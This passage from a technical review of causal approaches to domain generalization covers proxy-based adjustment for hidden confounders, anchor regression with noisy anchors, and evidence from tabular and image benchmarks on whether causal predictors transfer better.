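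death rate = 0.5 × share − 15 points.

At West, 72.1% of treated patients have low blood pressure, so the line predicts a death rate of 21.1%, which is correct. The line still holds even though the hospitals prescribe differently, because it depends only on how severity affects blood pressure and how it affects death among treated patients.

Two levels of severity require two training hospitals. In general, the method of Tsai and colleagues needs at least as many training domains, and at least as many proxy values, as the confounder has values. They also give an example with a continuous confounder in which no finite number of domains is enough.

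In *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025) estimate the effect of an intervention in the new domain, where they observe only the proxy. In the example, they would use the share with low blood pressure among all patients rather than among treated ones. At East that share is 50%, so the line gives a death rate of 10% if everyone received the drug. The corresponding line for untreated patients gives 20% if nobody did, so the drug's true effect is to lower the death rate by 10 percentage points.

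They tested the method on hotel searches, estimating how often users would click on a hotel if it stood at the top of the list. They used the hotel's price band as a proxy for its unrecorded qualities and measured the true click rates from searches with a random ranking. Over 18 hotels, the average error was 0.044, compared with 0.051 for the raw click rate at the top position in the training hotels. This gain is modest, and the proxy is questionable because the method requires price to be unrelated to the ranking once the hidden qualities are known, which fails if the website's algorithm uses price directly.

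A proxy may also be too coarse to separate all values of the confounder. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) group the values that the proxy cannot distinguish, and require only that the training domains mix these groups in sufficiently different ways. They prove that all bridge functions that fit the training domains give the same predictions in the new domain, but not that those predictions are correct. For example, if the proxy cannot distinguish two levels of severity and their ratio changes, the death rate can change while the proxy's distribution stays the same.

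In one of their simulations, with a continuous confounder and a coarse proxy, the mean squared error under the largest shift was 0.22 for their method, 0.41 for that of Tsai and colleagues and 0.47 for that of Prashant and colleagues. Ordinary training with a few labelled cases from the new domain, which their method also used, had an error of 0.28. The simulation breaks the other two methods' assumptions, so it mainly shows how much they depend on a good proxy.

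### Noisy measurements of an anchor

Anchor regression allows the anchor to affect the outcome and the confounder directly, but the analyst has to observe the anchor. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) covers the case where the analyst has only noisy measurements of it, such as income as a measure of socioeconomic status.

With one measurement S₁ of a single anchor, the method still minimises a worst-case risk, but over smaller shifts. Instead of covering shifts with up to γ times the anchor's mean square in training, it covers only

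1 + (γ − 1)ρ

times that amount, where ρ is the share of the variance of S₁ that comes from the anchor. In the running example, let S₁ be A plus independent noise of variance 1, so that ρ = 1/2. An analyst who sets γ = 9 then has protection only up to s = 5. The coefficient is 1.17 instead of 1.1, and its risk at s = 9 is 0.94 instead of 0.90. A larger γ would correct this, but the data on X, Y and S₁ generally do not reveal ρ.

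A second measurement S₂ with independent noise solves the problem. Oberst and colleagues replace the mean square of the part of the residual r that the anchor explains with

E[rS₁]·E[rS₂] / E[S₁S₂].

In the running example, both factors in the numerator equal 1 − b and the denominator equals 1, so the penalty is (1 − b)², the same as if A had been observed. With several anchors, each set of measurements must reflect every direction in which the anchors vary. If the two measurements share some of their noise, the denominator is too large and the protection again falls short.

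They predicted air pollution in five Chinese cities, holding out one season at a time and using temperature as the proxy. In 11 of the 20 cases, cross-validation selected no extra penalty, so the method reduced to least squares. In the other nine, the average squared error fell from 0.537 to 0.531, whether they used one or two artificially noisier copies of temperature. A version that also used the mean and variance of temperature in the test season had an error of 0.525.

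### Which method suits which change

In the table, the analyst observes X and Y in training unless noted otherwise. Each method also needs the conditions described above.

| What changes between domains | Method | What else the analyst must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Only X, through a valid instrument | Two-stage least squares and its nonlinear versions | The instrument or domain label |
| Only the spread of X's own noise | Causal Dantzig | Domain label |
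| X, Y or H, through additive effects of an anchor | Anchor regression | The anchor |
| The same, with a noisily measured anchor | Oberst and colleagues | Two measurements of the anchor with independent noise |
| The confounder's effect on Y | OVR, or Kivva and colleagues for a single input with non-normal noise | Domain label |
| How common each value of the confounder is | Prashant and colleagues | A proxy, or several training domains with outcomes in at least one; inputs from the new domain |
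| The same, with a proxy available in the new domain | Tsai and colleagues | Domain label and proxy in training; inputs and proxy in the new domain |
| The same, when the aim is to estimate a treatment's effect | Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues | Domain label and proxy in training; only the proxy in the new domain |

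## Whether causal predictors do better on real data

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers testing their own methods. Others have tested more broadly whether using only causes of the outcome, or enforcing invariance during training, helps a predictor do better in a new domain. On common benchmarks these approaches mostly haven't helped, although few of those benchmarks seem to contain the kind of shift that causal methods address.

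### Sixteen tabular tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In one of them, the model predicts whether a person has diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. After consulting published research and a medical practitioner, they compared three nested sets of inputs:

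- Causal inputs almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them. For diabetes these include sex, education and former smoking.
- Arguably causal inputs include all of these, plus inputs that plausibly affect the outcome even if the outcome may also affect them, such as obesity and diet.
- The full set adds everything else, including effects of diabetes such as high blood pressure.

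The causal set is often tiny. For hospital mortality it has 5 of the 7,491 inputs, and the arguably causal set has 1,445.

Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, neural networks and other models on each set, and chose the settings by accuracy on held-out cases from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, the full set gave the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal set likewise beat the causal set in all 16. In seven tasks, models with only the causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome for everybody. Causal inputs did not make accuracy more stable either. The drop in accuracy from the training domains to the new one was significantly smaller with the full set in seven tasks. The causal set did better only for hospital mortality, because its models predicted the more common outcome.

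In the five tasks that included effects of the outcome as inputs, adding even these to the causal inputs raised accuracy in the new domain, although models given only these effects sometimes did extremely badly there. Five causal learning methods, including IRM and V-REx, never did better than an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal inputs; none of the five uses an instrument.

Nastl and Hardt classed the inputs by judgement, which is open to objection. To test their classification, they removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal set, and drew 500 random subsets for each task. A subset clearly beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Accuracy on that task improved when the inputs left out the skill the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of whether the student answers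 correctly, so the exception doesn't support the case for causal inputs.

### Causal inputs are not the causal function

Hidden confounding is a more serious problem for interpreting the study. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that it may affect the relation between their causal inputs and the outcome. If it does, an ordinary regression on the causes doesn't recover the causal function. In the running example, X is the only cause of Y, but regressing Y on X gives a coefficient of 1.5 rather than 1.

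The input W = H + N from earlier has no effect on Y but is a noisy measurement of the confounder H. Least squares on X and W gives 1.33X + 0.33W, with risk (s + 2)/9.

| s in the test domain | Least squares on X alone | Least squares on X and W | Causal function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 6.5 | 3 | 1 |

Using both inputs gives a lower risk than using X alone at every s, and the risk rises more slowly. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern, which a hidden confounder produces here. Their study is evidence against selecting causal inputs, but it has no counterpart to the last column, so it does not test instrumental-variable estimates.

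In the table, the causal function loses to least squares until s reaches 3 when only X is available. When W is also available, it loses until s reaches 7, because W supplies evidence about the confounder that doesn't depend on A. Similarly, in Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal inputs gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. The real domains they studied may not differ that much. For unemployment, accuracy fell by only 1 to 2 percentage points in the new domain. Weak shifts could also explain why anchor regression gained little in intensive care and why the boosted control function mostly tied with ordinary trees in the housing experiment.

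The advantage of W disappears if its relation to the confounder changes. If W = −H + N in the new domain and s stays at 1, the risk of the predictor with both inputs rises from 0.33 to 1.22, above that of the causal function. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) has a similar example with real data on gene activity. It selected cases in which experimenters had intervened on a gene that was strongly correlated with the target gene but did not affect it. Predicting from an invariant subset of genes produced less severe errors than pooling all the data.

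### Which relations changed in the tabular data

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined the three tasks where causal inputs had done worst relative to the full set. Many inputs classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income-prediction task, had the least stable relation to the outcome, while the relation for many non-causal inputs hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. A third possibility is that the effects themselves differ between places. Nastl and Hardt mention, for example, that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California.

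To show that causal inputs can win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise,

where x is the causal input, r holds the others, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1 in the test domain, the model with all inputs predicted better, and when s changed to −1, the model with x alone did. A complete reversal is more than is needed. If r has mean 0 and is independent of x, the two models' excess errors are proportional to (1 − s)² and s², so the model with x alone wins as soon as s falls below 1/2. As written, though, the equation makes r a cause of y whose effect changes, so it is an odd model of a non-causal association.

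Reddy and colleagues attribute the original finding to hidden confounders. They argue that non-causal inputs help because they carry information about these confounders, as W does. They compared the same sets of inputs on tabular benchmarks, drawing each method's settings at random. The table gives the average percentage accuracy in the new domains.

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
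|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For boosted trees, nearly all of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal inputs. Adding the remaining inputs gains another 0.3 points for boosted trees but slightly reduces the accuracy of the neural network and V-REx. So the evidence against leaving out probable causes is stronger than the evidence for adding inputs that have no effect on the outcome.

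Accuracy can also fail to reveal confounding. In the hospital example, a predictor fitted at North ranks treated and untreated patients in the wrong order at South. But every group's risk of death is below 50% at both hospitals, so the most accurate classification is always "survives", and the confounded and causal predictors both score 77.5%. A doctor comparing predicted risks would notice the difference. Nastl and Hardt suggest that ordinary models do well for a related reason, namely that the best classifier in one domain is the best in all if the domains are reweighted versions of one another. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs, but a shift in a hidden confounder can make them depend on the outcome too.

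Nastl and Hardt say that their findings are consistent with causal theory but suggest its assumptions are unrealistic, and that its proponents now have to produce real benchmarks where causal methods succeed. That seems reasonable for tabular data of this kind. An analyst who expects a new domain to differ about as much as the domains in their study did should use all the inputs.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

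Image researchers had found a similar result a few years earlier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed because published comparisons used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Its first version had seven image datasets and nine algorithms. They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings per algorithm, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks. For most datasets they used strong data augmentation and ResNet-50, a larger network than in most earlier work.

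They compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings: by accuracy on held-out cases from the training domains, on a training domain left out for this purpose, and on cases from the test domain. They don't consider the last a valid way to benchmark, since those cases would be unavailable in real use. The table shows percentages for the coloured digits and for the average of the other six datasets.

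| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits: ordinary training | Coloured digits: IRM | Other six: ordinary training | Other six: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training cases | 52.0 | 51.8 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| A left-out training domain | 34.2 | 36.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 69.0 |

IRM has a large advantage on the coloured digits only when the test domain guides the choice of settings. In the original version of the task, colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training domains. A network that uses colour therefore scores better on held-out training cases, and also on a left-out training domain, because colour is just as helpful there. A strong penalty proves better only on cases with reversed colours. Choosing settings on the test domain, as IV-DG's researchers partly did, gives the algorithm information about that domain that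 it was supposed to do without.

Under any single rule for choosing settings, no algorithm's average beat that of ordinary training by more than a point. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed, which later grew to 14 algorithms, revealed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were more cautious, noting that some competing methods might also improve with a larger network and better tuning.

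Choosing settings by accuracy in the training domains, as Nastl and Hardt did, biases the comparison towards predictors that exploit a confounder. In the running example, this rule would always set anchor regression's γ to 1, which makes it least squares. An invariance method therefore needs its own way of choosing settings, such as the independence test in PULSE. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm as incomplete if it doesn't include a way to choose its settings.

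### Whether the benchmarks contain the relevant shifts

*OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of change between domains. In a diversity shift, the new domain contains inputs unlike those in training, such as sketches after photographs. In a correlation shift, a misleading association changes, as with the coloured digits. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) traces correlation shift to a latent variable related to both the labels and some of the features, so it resembles hidden confounding more closely than diversity shift does. Most datasets in DomainBed combine images of different styles or from different sources, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think the domain affects the relation between image and label only in the coloured digits.

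Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose a way to check whether a benchmark detects reliance on misleading associations. In a benchmark that does, models that exploit these associations gain accuracy in the training domains but lose it in the new one. The check is to train many models, measure each one's accuracy in both places, and look at the correlation. A strong positive correlation, a pattern called accuracy on the line, means that the benchmark is misspecified for this purpose. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that in a suitable benchmark the misleading associations must reverse, or become weak enough, in the new domain.

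In the running example, raising b from 1 to 1.5 always lowers the training risk. At s = 1 it lowers the test risk by the same amount. At s = 9 the test risk falls only until b = 1.1 and then rises, so beyond that point models with lower training risk have higher risk in the new domain.

Salaudeen and colleagues applied the check to datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, and found that most show accuracy on the line. Good results from ordinary training on those datasets are therefore poor evidence that misleading associations are harmless. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of how they can do harm. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes doctors insert after diagnosis, so it could miss patients not yet treated. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues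 recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

The result of this check depends on which models are included. In the running example, b = 0, 1 and 1.5 have risks of 5, 1 and 0.5 in training, and 13, 1 and 2.5 at s = 9. The correlation between training and new-domain risk is 0.98 because b = 0 does badly in both, yet the causal coefficient (b = 1) beats least squares (b = 1.5) in the new domain. Including many poor models could therefore make a useful benchmark look misspecified. A misspecified benchmark could also look useful. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can also break the positive correlation.

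Averaging over test cases can also hide the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of images on which models did worse the better they had done in training. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. A search like this can pick up chance patterns, but the images in each group had recognisable content in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

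In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark designed around misleading associations often do poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the actual problem. For an analyst with hospital data, that would mean a benchmark in which prescribing or admission policies changed, rather than one with cartoons and sketches.

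### Image benchmarks in 2026

Large pretrained models have changed what the older image benchmarks measure. On PACS, the four-style collection used to test IV-DG, published results with conventional networks remain in the 80s. A table in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 81.1% for IRM, 83.8% for ordinary training and 87.3% for the best method. By contrast, the method guided by language embeddings mentioned earlier reaches 98.5%.

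Part of the improvement may come from models having seen the test styles, such as sketches, during pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated. It also notes that CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, has high accuracy on these benchmarks without further training, possibly because its pretraining data overlap with them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and using several test domains.

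Some image tasks remain harder. HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* lists published results for Terra Incognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs. The highest score listed is 69.6%, and a CLIP model scores 61.9%. Ordinary training scored 47.2% in the original DomainBed comparison.

Gains measured on small networks are hard to carry over to this setting. IV-DG's instrumental-variable step raised accuracy on PACS from 81.6% to 84.4% with ResNet-18, removing about 15% of the errors, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached 85.7% with ordinary training on the larger ResNet-50. At 98.5% accuracy, removing the same proportion of errors would add about 0.2 points, which is less than the usual variation between runs.

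However, pretraining does not remove the underlying problem. In the text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, ordinary training did badly on reversed cues even with a pretrained language model. A similar experiment with a large image model would test the instrumental-variable approach much better than another average on PACS, if the dataset had a hidden influence that changes between domains and a plausible instrument.
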